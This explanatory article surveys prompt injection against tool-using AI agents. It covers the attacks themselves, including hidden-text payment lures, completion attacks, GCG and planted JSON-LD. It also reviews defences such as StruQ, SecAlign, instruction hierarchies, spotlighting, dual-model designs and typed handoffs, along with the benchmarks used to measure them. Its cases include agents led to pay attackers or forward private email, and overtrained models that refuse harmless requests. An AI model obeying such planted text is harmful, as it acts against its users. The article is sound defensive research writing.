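# Prompt injection through free text, and the case for structured data channels and APIs for AI agents

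## How text that an agent reads can steer it

In a prompt injection attack, text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, makes a large language model depart from what its user or developer asked. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that act in repeated steps by calling tools (functions that send mail, fetch pages, move money or run code) and reading what those tools return. Planted text that would make a chatbot give a bad answer may make an agent forward a private document or pay a stranger.

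The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Engineers have since proposed four broad responses. They can train models to resist planted text. They can give the agent that acts only checked values, such as numbers and yes-or-no answers, instead of free text. They can give agents programming interfaces instead of pages written for people, or they can limit what a deceived agent can do. How much each response can achieve depends on how text reaches a model.

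### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The agent works in a loop, which Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The agent's context, meaning all the text the model gets at one step, starts with only a system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and sets rules of conduct. The agent program adds the user's request and sends the whole context to the model. The model returns a decision, in this case a call to the tool that fetches email. The program runs the tool, adds the tool output (the messages) to the context, and sends the longer context back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call.

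By the second pass, the context contains text written by the developer, the user and everyone who sent an email that morning. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. Markers separate the parts. Choi and colleagues distinguish markers around each tool call and its output, around each item in the output, such as an email, and around each field of an item, such as the sender or the body. But the markers are tokens too, and while a conventional program would parse them by fixed rules, a model only uses them, like everything else in the context, to predict what comes next.

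One of the messages might come from an office manager who is ordering lunch and asks every recipient to reply with a sandwich choice. A good summary would mention the request, but an agent that can also send email might reply and order the user a sandwich. The user, who only wanted a summary, would then have had an email sent in their name, even though nobody had attacked the agent. The loop allows this because the program runs whichever tool call the model returns. A user who had told the agent to deal with the morning's email might have welcomed the same reply, so the wording of a message alone can't determine whether it counts as an instruction. That depends on what the user wanted, which the model has to work out from the same run of text that contains the email.

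### Kinds of prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile text, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to ignore its developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider leaves the text somewhere the model will later read it. Kai Greshake and colleagues gave an early account of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Bing Chat and on applications of their own. They argued that a model which retrieves outside material lets attackers reach its users remotely. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker can do only what any member of the public can, such as send an email or post a review, and that the agent, its tools and the email service all work as intended.

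Indirect injection comes in two forms, which call for different defences. In instruction injection, the model obeys planted text as a command. A hostile version of the lunch email might tell the agent to forward the user's confidential messages, and the agent would do so instead of writing the summary. In data injection, the agent keeps to the user's task but mistakes planted text for trusted data. For example, the email service fills in the sender's address, but the sender writes the body. If the model mistakes part of the body for a separate message from the user's manager, the agent may act on a request it would have ignored from a stranger.

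Choi and colleagues put the difference in a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the model is a function of the instructions *I*, the trusted data *T* and the untrusted data *U*. The attacker can add text *A* to the untrusted data and to nothing else. The attack works when the model's output is nearly what it would have been had *A* stood somewhere better protected:

- Instruction injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)
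- Data injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The left-hand sides are identical, so the attacker does the same thing in both cases, but a different boundary fails in each. A defence that keeps planted text out of *I* may do nothing to keep it out of *T*, and several defences in Choi and colleagues' experiments had this gap.

### SQL injection and the missing boundary

Web developers met a similar problem in the late 1990s with SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. To look up a customer, a shop's website might take a ready-made SQL command and insert the name a visitor typed, enclosed in quotation marks. If the name contains a quotation mark, the database treats that mark as the end of the name and the rest as part of the command. A visitor who knows SQL can use this to read or delete the whole customer table.

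A parameterised query prevents this kind of injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and passes the name separately as a value. The database determines the command's structure before the name is filled in, so it can only compare the name with the names in the table, whatever characters it contains. The developer does not have to recognise hostile input or keep a list of forbidden phrases.

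In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that security engineers should not expect an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models, as many do. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction that already exists. A language model has no such distinction. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, which can include both a recruiter's request to score a CV and a sentence the candidate has hidden in that CV. Developers try to impose the distinction by filtering for injections, training models to favour instructions over data, and marking where data begins. David C concludes that they may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

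The premise is widely shared; Choi and colleagues also trace indirect injection to the lack of an enforced boundary within the context. But the conclusion rules out only a guarantee. A model with no built-in boundary might still learn to respect one nearly every time, and experiments are needed to measure how often. The argument also applies only to text that has entered the context, so it is not an objection to a design that keeps the text out. SQL injection, the comparison case, does have a complete remedy, but the remedy works only where developers apply it. David C describes SQL injection as now rare in websites, yet in March 2024 the US agencies CISA and the FBI issued a joint alert because manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw, some two decades after the remedy became known.

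David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone gets a program to use powers on their behalf that they lack themselves. For example, the sender of a hostile email could get an agent to send mail from the user's account, which the sender cannot do directly. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by having it check whose authority is behind each request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because nobody can make that fix inside the model, and he advises developers to put the limits in ordinary code around it.

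### What "structured" can mean

The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) largely agrees with the NCSC article that some risk of confusion remains as long as trusted instructions and untrusted content share one context. Many proposed remedies are called structured, but only some stop the two from sharing a context.

"Structured" sometimes refers to the layout of a prompt. The developer puts tags or special tokens around untrusted text and tells the model to treat everything between them as data, a technique that Microsoft researchers named spotlighting. David C accepts that such marks make injection harder, but the untrusted text is still in the context, and the marks protect against it only as long as the model follows them. Tool outputs in JSON or YAML have the same weakness. These formats attach a field name to each value, which can identify a passage as the body of an email but doesn't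 limit what the body contains.

"Structured" can also describe what one model may pass to another. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and passes values to a privileged model, which chooses the actions. Ordinary code checks every value against a schema, a declaration of which fields a message has and what kind of value each may hold. For the lunch email, the privileged model might receive only the type of message (an invitation, from a fixed list) and whether the sender wants a reply (yes or no). The privileged model can't follow instructions in the email because none of the email's wording reaches it. However, the values may still be false, and the choice of sandwiches is lost unless someone included a field for it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* reports that the wider family of designs that process outside material in a separate context is effective, but adds complexity and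 makes it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources.

The third use is in services that offer an application programming interface, or API, which is a set of requests that one program accepts from another, with a declared form for the answers. An agent that books a flight through an airline's API does not have to read the airline's web pages, which may contain advertisements and hidden text. But a hotel's API may well return guest reviews, and a review is still free text written by a stranger, even when it arrives in a named field. An API therefore gives an agent the protection of typed values only in the fields that are typed.

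Attackers already exploit the confusion between formats that label data and formats that restrict it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 1,996 injections in the structured data of web pages, most of them in JSON-LD. Websites use this format to give search engines facts about a page, such as a product's price. Although all of the structured data had named fields, those fields could hold any text.

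### Measuring attacks and defences

Researchers judge a defence by two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Both figures are needed because an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that much later work relies on. It simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every goal in the same environment, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 cases. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 cases. Version 1.2.1, as *SecOPD*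 (2026) describes it, has 949 cases, and the whole increase is in the office suite. Code checks the agent's answer and the simulated accounts to decide whether the agent completed the user's task and the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo also reports utility under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. *SecOPD* reports a measure with nearly the same name, but counts every case in which the agent completes the user's task, even if the attacker also succeeds.

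The first results are now out of date. In 2024, every model solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and the best fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 92% of the Slack cases. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro completes 89.5% of ordinary tasks and that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeds against it less than 10% of the time. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced that rate to 0.0% but also reduced utility to 54.4%. That is a bad tradeoff for most users, and anyone who measures only attack success would miss it.

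An attack success rate of zero can also overstate how well an agent resists attacks. In the experiments for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the transcripts showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers then changed the prompt to tell the agent that it had enough information to act, so that hesitation would be mistaken for resistance less often. They also counted results under both AgentDojo's strict rule and a relaxed rule of their own. Under the strict rule, an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, so an agent that tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong counts as safe. The relaxed rule counts such attempts as successful attacks.

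Benchmark results also depend on the choice of attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, criticises current benchmarks for relying on prewritten templates that ignore what the agent is doing at the time. Debenedetti and colleagues had given the same warning about static attacks when they released AgentDojo, because it is easy to build a defence that stops any one known attack. They intended other researchers to add adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises based on how the defence responds. A low success rate for the attacks that came with the benchmark is a minimum requirement for a defence, but it is little evidence that the defence would stop a determined attacker.

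### Attacks seen in 2026

Evidence of what attackers do comes mainly from searches of the public web and from security companies' monitoring of their own customers. The most careful count is by Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of one monthly release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion, or roughly one page in 124,000. The sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of these injections. Only 1.8% came from visitors' comments and posts, which is how a stranger would attack through someone else's site. Across the full collection, which adds results from two other search services, thousands of injections were meant to protect content from AI systems or to unmask bots, and about 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation.

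Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted text worked by having 13 models summarise 100 of the pages in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of the trials with plain text and in 1.1% of those with a snapshot of the rendered page, which preserves signs of what a visitor would see. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of trials. The models had no tools and one simple task, so these rates can't be applied to a whole agent. The count of pages is a minimum, because the search looked for known phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions. Such a search would mostly miss data injection, which need not contain any of those phrases.

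Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a similar search, which found mostly pranks, attempts at search engine promotion and efforts to keep AI agents away, along with a few attempts at data theft that looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the growth may be from a very small base. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and inferred that organised tooling was behind them. That is possible, but shared wording is weak evidence for it, because Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, most of which came from ordinary site operators.

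Neither web search covers private email or company documents, but security products monitor some of that traffic. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (July 2026) states that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May and approached 1% of observed prompts. Check Point's promotional page for the report, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, presents this under the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". Check Point measured the length of the payloads and inferred that they were indirect because long payloads are more typical of text hidden in content. The inference is plausible, but the rate would also rise if Check Point improved its detector or if its customers began running more agents, and a detection does not show whether any model obeyed the payload.

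*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in the summer of 2026, provides the clearest case of attackers targeting agents for money. It documents two live campaigns. In one, a site posed as the documentation for a software library and used hidden text and JSON-LD to present a three-dollar payment as the fix for a programming error. In the other, a site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden text claiming that the site was genuine. Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 different models, four of which paid. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site, each in a different set-up, but only when they did not have the genuine page for comparison.

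These tests show that the pages could work on some models, but not that they ever worked on an agent in real use. Zscaler found that the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger sums than the site demanded, and suggested that the attackers may have used the wallet in earlier schemes. SC Media also reported that none of the payments matched the amount requested. The site displayed its payment options to human visitors as well. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, nonetheless states that agents made unauthorised payments and that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report documents no such losses, and the OECD entry's summary is labelled "AI generated".

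## The case for training models to tell instructions from data

Zscaler tested 26 models in the same agent and only four paid the attackers, so the difference must have come from the models. If some models already resist a page that fools others, developers may be able to train all of them to resist it.

On this view, language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because of how they are trained. At first, a model only continues text. Developers then train it further on requests paired with good answers, a step called instruction tuning, and it learns to follow the instructions in its input. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) calls standard instruction tuning a core contributor to prompt injection, because it teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear. Models that don't understand instructions are not susceptible. Trained on different examples, a model might learn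 to follow instructions in one part of its input and ignore them in another.

If a laboratory trained one model well, everyone who builds on it would also benefit, as long as they tell the model which text is untrusted. With SQL injection, every developer has to apply the remedy. Chen and colleagues contrast sharing one model across applications with Jatmo, an earlier method that kept the success rate of attacks below 1% but needed a separately trained model for each task.

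The agent also keeps its full ability to read free text. A well-trained model could read the whole lunch email, report the request and list the sandwiches, even though nobody had planned a field for sandwiches. The training doesn't make the model more expensive to run.

### StruQ: one input for the prompt, another for the data

StruQ, short for structured queries, uses the idea behind parameterised SQL queries. An application passes its prompt and the outside data separately instead of joining them into one string. A front end made of ordinary code puts them into a fixed template, and a specially trained model processes the result.

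StruQ's front end is designed to stop data from imitating the prompt template. Chen and colleagues started from the template of Alpaca, an earlier instruction-tuned model. That template introduces each section with hash marks, a word such as "instruction" and a colon. Anyone can type those characters, so StruQ replaces them with five reserved tokens that have no other use, and deletes from the data any string that would produce one. It repeats the deletion until no such string remains, because removing one can join the pieces of another.

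This stops the strongest of the hand-written attacks, the completion attack. The planted text gives a false answer to the user's request and then adds what looks like a new section with another request, so the model treats the first task as finished. When the false headings matched the real ones, the attack succeeded against an undefended Llama-7B in 96% of trials.

But planted text can also give an order without any headings, and no filter can delete everything that reads like an order, so the model has to learn to ignore orders in the data. Chen and colleagues took an existing set of training examples, each with an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. They left half of the examples unchanged to preserve the model's general ability. In a quarter, they added the instruction from another, randomly chosen example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they added such an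 instruction along with a false answer and made-up headings, as in a completion attack. They left all examples without data unchanged.

The correct answer was always the answer to the original instruction. For example, if the instruction asks whether an email is trying to sell something and the email ends with a question about dinosaurs, the model should only say whether it is a sales email. The planted instructions come from the same collection as the real ones, so the model can't tell them apart by topic or wording, only by position. Chen and colleagues suspect this is one reason StruQ did better than BIPIA, a similar method whose planted instructions came from a different source. In their tests, BIPIA also halved the model's utility.

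StruQ trained two open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, to tell instructions from data, then tested each on 208 tasks whose data contained a planted instruction to print a particular word. No hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and most never succeeded. GPT-4 judged the models' utility by comparing their answers with those of an older model. Utility rose from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and fell from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

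Optimised attacks, in which a program searches for wording that works, succeeded much more often. Tree-of-Attacks, in which a second language model rewrites the injection about 100 times, succeeded in 9% of trials against the trained Llama and 36% against the trained Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the target model's internal calculations to choose tokens, succeeded in 58% and 56% of trials, respectively. Before training, both attacks had succeeded at least 97% of the time. GCG needs access to the model's weights and far more computing time than a hand-written attack, so it is closer to a worst case than to what a stranger could do by email. Chen and colleagues think these attacks worked because they fitted each injection to the user's task, whereas the training examples had used unrelated instructions.

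### SecAlign: training against the wrong answer

Sizhe Chen, the first author of *StruQ*, was also the first author of two successors. The first, *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), traced StruQ's weakness to its training objective, which raises the probability of the right answer. In a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, raising the probability of "cat" lowers that of "dog". But a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10<sup>45</sup> possible answers of just ten tokens, so making one of them likelier does little to make the particular answer an attacker wants less likely.

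SecAlign therefore trains on three things: an input *x* that contains an injection, the answer *g* to the real instruction, and the answer *b* to the planted one. It uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching models which of two answers people prefer. Training minimises this quantity:

−log σ( β log [π(*g*|*x*) / π₀(*g*|*x*)] − β log [π(*b*|*x*) / π₀(*b*|*x*)] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as *g* gains probability relative to *b*. The comparison with π₀ discourages the model from drifting far from the original. In Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the bad answer to −140, and SecAlign lowered it to −300.

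The examples take almost no work to make, because nobody has to write attacks or grade responses. The planted instruction comes from another training example, which already has a good answer, and that answer serves as *b*.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on five models, using three hand-written attacks and three optimised ones. The table gives the success rate of the best attack of each type.

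| Model | Hand-written, undefended | Hand-written, StruQ | Hand-written, SecAlign | Optimised, undefended | Optimised, StruQ | Optimised, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59% | 2% | 0% | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 51% | 0% | 0% | 97% | 45% | 8% |
| Llama-7B | 75% | 0.5% | 0% | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 4% | 0% | 95% | 41% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 43% | 9% |

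Utility on the main test barely changed, though scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by two or three points. The zeros are for a single planted request, placed at the end of the data, to print one word. On a larger set of about 9,100 different planted instructions, attacks on the SecAlign version of Llama3-8B-Instruct succeeded 6.5% of the time when the instruction came at the end of the data and 11.0% when it came at the start. Training had always put the planted instruction at the end, so the model seemed to have learned something about position as well as the difference between prompt and data.

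### From small models to agents

That shortcut caused utility on AgentDojo's agent tasks to fall from 59.8% to 6.2% when Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied the SecAlign recipe to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The model had learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent, the user's request comes after the developer's system prompt, so the model ignored the user. When asked to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice, a model trained with injections only at the end of the input returned an empty reply.

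Chen and colleagues put about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. They also replaced the old training answers, which came from a long-outdated OpenAI model, with answers the Llama model itself had given before the training, so that it would not have to learn another model's style. Either change alone left utility at 15.5%, but both together raised it to 84.5%. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% against the undefended model.

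The gain in utility over the undefended model is probably specific to that Llama model, which often failed to make tool calls or got stuck in loops before the training. Qwen3.6-27B gives a better idea of the usual loss of utility. Its utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. None of the training examples involved agents, so the training also worked on a kind of task that it had not covered. Training the 70B model took seven hours on eight processors.

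A model trained to ignore instructions in data can still work with text that contains them, and in one test it did so better than an undefended model. Chen and colleagues asked models to rewrite sentences that were themselves commands. The undefended Llama model paraphrased 19.8% of them correctly, and the trained one 78.9%. Agents need this ability for tasks such as editing a manual or summarising a list of requests.

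### Ranking sources by authority

StruQ and SecAlign distinguish two kinds of text, but an agent receives text from a developer, a user and strangers. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed a ranking for OpenAI's models that puts the system prompt first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs and tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore or refuse one that conflicts with them. For instance, a bot that the developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

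Wallace and colleagues taught a model this ranking with two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They also trained a second model to write injections for search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the first model.

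The experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date. The largest improvement, 63%, was in keeping the system prompt secret. Resistance to attacks left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser, also improved by up to 34%. The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

However, Wallace and colleagues simplified the ranking for tool outputs. They assumed the model should ignore every instruction on a web page or in a tool output, and left refinements for later. That works for a user who wants the morning's email summarised, but a model that had fully learned this rule would be less useful to a user who has told the agent to act on the requests in it.

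OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini in 2024, and ranking instructions by role has since become normal practice. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes providers as deliberately training models to put higher-ranked instructions first. It adds that ordinary training data reinforces this, because models in recorded conversations usually follow their system prompts. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises the model more for more serious violations.

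*Meta-SecAlign* also tested two commercial models from 2025, with the untrusted text in a tool output. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 0.2% of cases against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. But on the large set of varied planted instructions, at least one of six hand-written attacks succeeded in 52.6% of cases against GPT-5 and 74.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 4.0% for the trained Llama model. Those instructions were mostly harmless extra requests, so the commercial models may have learned to avoid suspicious actions more than to separate instructions from data. Chen and colleagues caution that the commercial services may also include hidden filters, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training.

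### Marking text and separating it inside the network

Developers who can't retrain a model can instead use spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests three versions. Delimiting puts symbols before and after the text. Datamarking inserts a symbol throughout the text, for example in place of every space. Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read.

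On 1,000 documents with planted requests to print a keyword, delimiting about halved the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Datamarking cut it from around 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0.0%. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can copy them. They also suggest choosing the marks at random for each request.

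The marks may not work for the reason intended. Hines and colleagues wanted them to remind the model continuously where the text came from. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version on Gemini that inserted a marker every eight characters, and concluded that it worked mainly by breaking the attack's trigger phrases into unfamiliar tokens. If so, the marks made the model worse at recognising commands in the text but did not train it to ignore them.

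A more ambitious approach changes the network. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "delete" normally gets the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the source from the surrounding text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives instructions and data different embeddings. The program around the model labels each token as instruction or data, and text in an email cannot change its own label, whatever symbols it contains. The model then rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*).

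Zverev and colleagues then trained six small models on ordinary examples that included no attacks. With ASIDE, the models scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher than with conventional markers on a measure that rewards following an extra instruction in the prompt and ignoring the same instruction in the data. Averaged over the models, attack success fell on all four tests of indirect injection, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one and from 45% to 36% on another. The results varied widely between models. Mistral 7B improved greatly on all four tests, while Llama 2 7B did slightly worse on one.

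To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues gave the planted instructions ordinary embeddings in an otherwise identical model, and the model followed them almost twice as often. An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned quantity to the embeddings instead of rotating them, and it produced no consistent improvement. They found that ISE's signal was perfectly clear in the first layer but faded in later ones. All these tests used single requests, so they don't show how ASIDE would perform in an agent that reads many tool outputs in a row.

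### A learned separation

The researchers who developed these methods do not claim to guarantee security. *StruQ* set the standard that a system must not follow instructions in the data "under any conditions". Its filter meets that standard for the reserved tokens, which its code always deletes, but the model does not, because training only makes the right answer more probable. Chen and colleagues write that SecAlign cannot reach 100% security and should be one layer among several, and *Meta-SecAlign* acknowledges that strong adaptive attacks still succeed. Even ASIDE enforces only the label, because the model learns from training how to respond to a rotated embedding.

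Hines and colleagues compare prompt injection to a weakness in old telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same wire as the conversation. Engineers moved the signals to high frequencies so that speech would not trigger them by accident, but hobbyists could still make free calls by playing the right tones. The lasting solution was to send the signals through a separate channel. Hines and colleagues see no straightforward way to do the same with current language models.

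All the methods also depend on someone correctly labeling which text is untrusted. Training makes labeling mistakes more harmful because, as *When Context Gets Root* points out, a model that has learned to trust a privileged label gives more weight to any text that carries it. The training mostly covers commands, so a model that has learned to ignore them may still be vulnerable to data injection.

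## The case for passing only typed values to the agent that acts

A model trained to resist prompt injection still reads untrusted text and has to treat it as data. The alternative is to keep that text away from the model that chooses the actions, and to give that model only numbers, yes-or-no answers, and items from a list the developer wrote. An attacker can't put their own words into these values, so no outsider can tell the model what to do.

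This argument would hold even for a model that obeyed every order it read, just as a parameterised query is safe whatever name a visitor types. But something has to read the lunch email, and an agent that learns nothing from its email isn't much use. The hard part is deciding how much to let through, and in what form.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model chooses the actions, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. He assumes that an attacker could take over the quarantined model at any moment. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, runs the tools and carries messages between the models.

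Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email, which is the lunch invitation. The privileged model requests the email from the controller, which stores the text under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the real text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the answer as VAR2, and signals that the summary is ready. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name VAR2, and the controller swaps in the summary when it displays the reply. The user reads the summary, but the privileged model receives only the two names. Such variables are opaque, because the privileged model can pass them on but can't read their contents.

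Opaque variables protect the choice of action but not the action's content. If the user wants to answer the email, the quarantined model drafts the answer and the privileged model sends it without reading it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that a hijacked quarantined model could fill the draft with any private information it had access to, or with a new injection aimed at the user's coworkers.

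Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. He worried most that developers adding features would make a mistake and let untrusted text through to the privileged model, which would undo all the protection. He allowed the quarantined model's output to reach the privileged model only when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because code can check that the answer is one of them before safely passing it on.

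### One model for each document

The exception is enough for many tasks that process every document in the same way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a map-reduce pattern for such tasks. For example, a user might ask an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. In the "map" step, the agent starts a separate quarantined model for each file, and each model returns only a yes or no for whether its file is an invoice. The "reduce" step collects the files marked yes and sends them.

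An attacker can get a hostile file sent to the accountants, but could have done that just by making it look like an invoice. The attacker can't use it to get any other file sent, because the model that reads it makes no decisions about other files. The reduce step, which uses the map step's answers, can be ordinary code that tolerates a few false inputs. It can also be a language model with tools, as long as code first checks that the answers can't contain an injection, for example by requiring each one to be a number.

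Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to a shopping assistant that reads product reviews. A quarantined model marks each review against fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", so a review can affect only the product it is about. However, someone has to choose the categories in advance, and a customer who knows little about toasters may leave out the ones that matter.

For job applications, the same approach reduces each CV to values such as years of experience. If a written summary is also needed, the privileged model uses the job advertisement to draft a template with blanks for the values, and writes a program to fill them in. The result might be a sentence saying that one candidate has four more years of experience than the others. An applicant could still fool the quarantined model into reporting too many years, but could not change the wording around the number.

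### Tasks that depend on the data

An agent that handles only opaque variables has to choose its actions without knowing what the data contain. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define which tasks allow this. In simplified notation, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the user's inbox, files and so on contain the data *d*. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

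⋂<sub>*d*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, because the same two tool calls work whatever the emails say. But suppose the user asks the agent to check those emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The right tool calls now depend on what the emails say, and a privileged model that sees only the name VAR1 can't tell whether they contain a request. Asking the quarantined model doesn't help if the answer comes back as another opaque variable.

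Costa and colleagues classified 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as data dependent under this definition. They also measured how many tasks GPT-4o completed, without attacks, when it could read everything and when it had only opaque variables.

| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | Utility, reading everything | Utility, opaque variables only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 5.0% | 75.0% | 47.5% |
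| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 43.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 57.4% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 38.1% |

Data-dependent tasks account for only part of the loss. The restricted agent also failed at tasks such as summarising a message, because it had no quarantined model to consult. The dual-model design can do these tasks.

Costa and colleagues propose asking the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request and showing the privileged model only the yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second query puts the date, time and participants into an opaque variable, which is passed directly to the calendar tool. The emails then influence the choice of action by a single bit. Costa and colleagues rank types of value by how much information each can carry, from yes-or-no values through fixed lists to unrestricted text. However, they left such constrained answers out of their experiments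 because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, made typed answers into a general method and tested it. The quarantined model may send the privileged model values of four types:

- integers
- floating-point numbers, which can include decimals
- Booleans, meaning true or false
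- enums, meaning one item from a finite list of strings

Jacob and colleagues argue that an instruction needs some free text, so numbers can't contain one. The same applies to Booleans, which are equivalent to 0 or 1. An enum contains words, but the developer wrote them and checked that they were safe.

A single answer can combine several of these values, and Jacob and colleagues call the whole set a handoff. The developer describes the handoff in a schema, and structured outputs, a feature that most model providers offer, enforce it. They typically do this by blocking any token that would break the schema as the model generates its answer. An attacker who has taken over the quarantined model therefore can't make it return a sentence to the privileged model.

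Jacob and colleagues limit lists to a small maximum length because a list of a thousand integers could spell out a message, with each number standing for a letter, and a capable model might decode it. A single integer could also encode a message if nothing limits its digits. Their general rule sets no range for integers, so developers who adopt the method should set one for each field.

The privileged model may send anything to the quarantined model, which may still fill opaque variables. If the quarantined model passes no typed values back, the method is the same as the dual-model design, so it can handle every task that design can.

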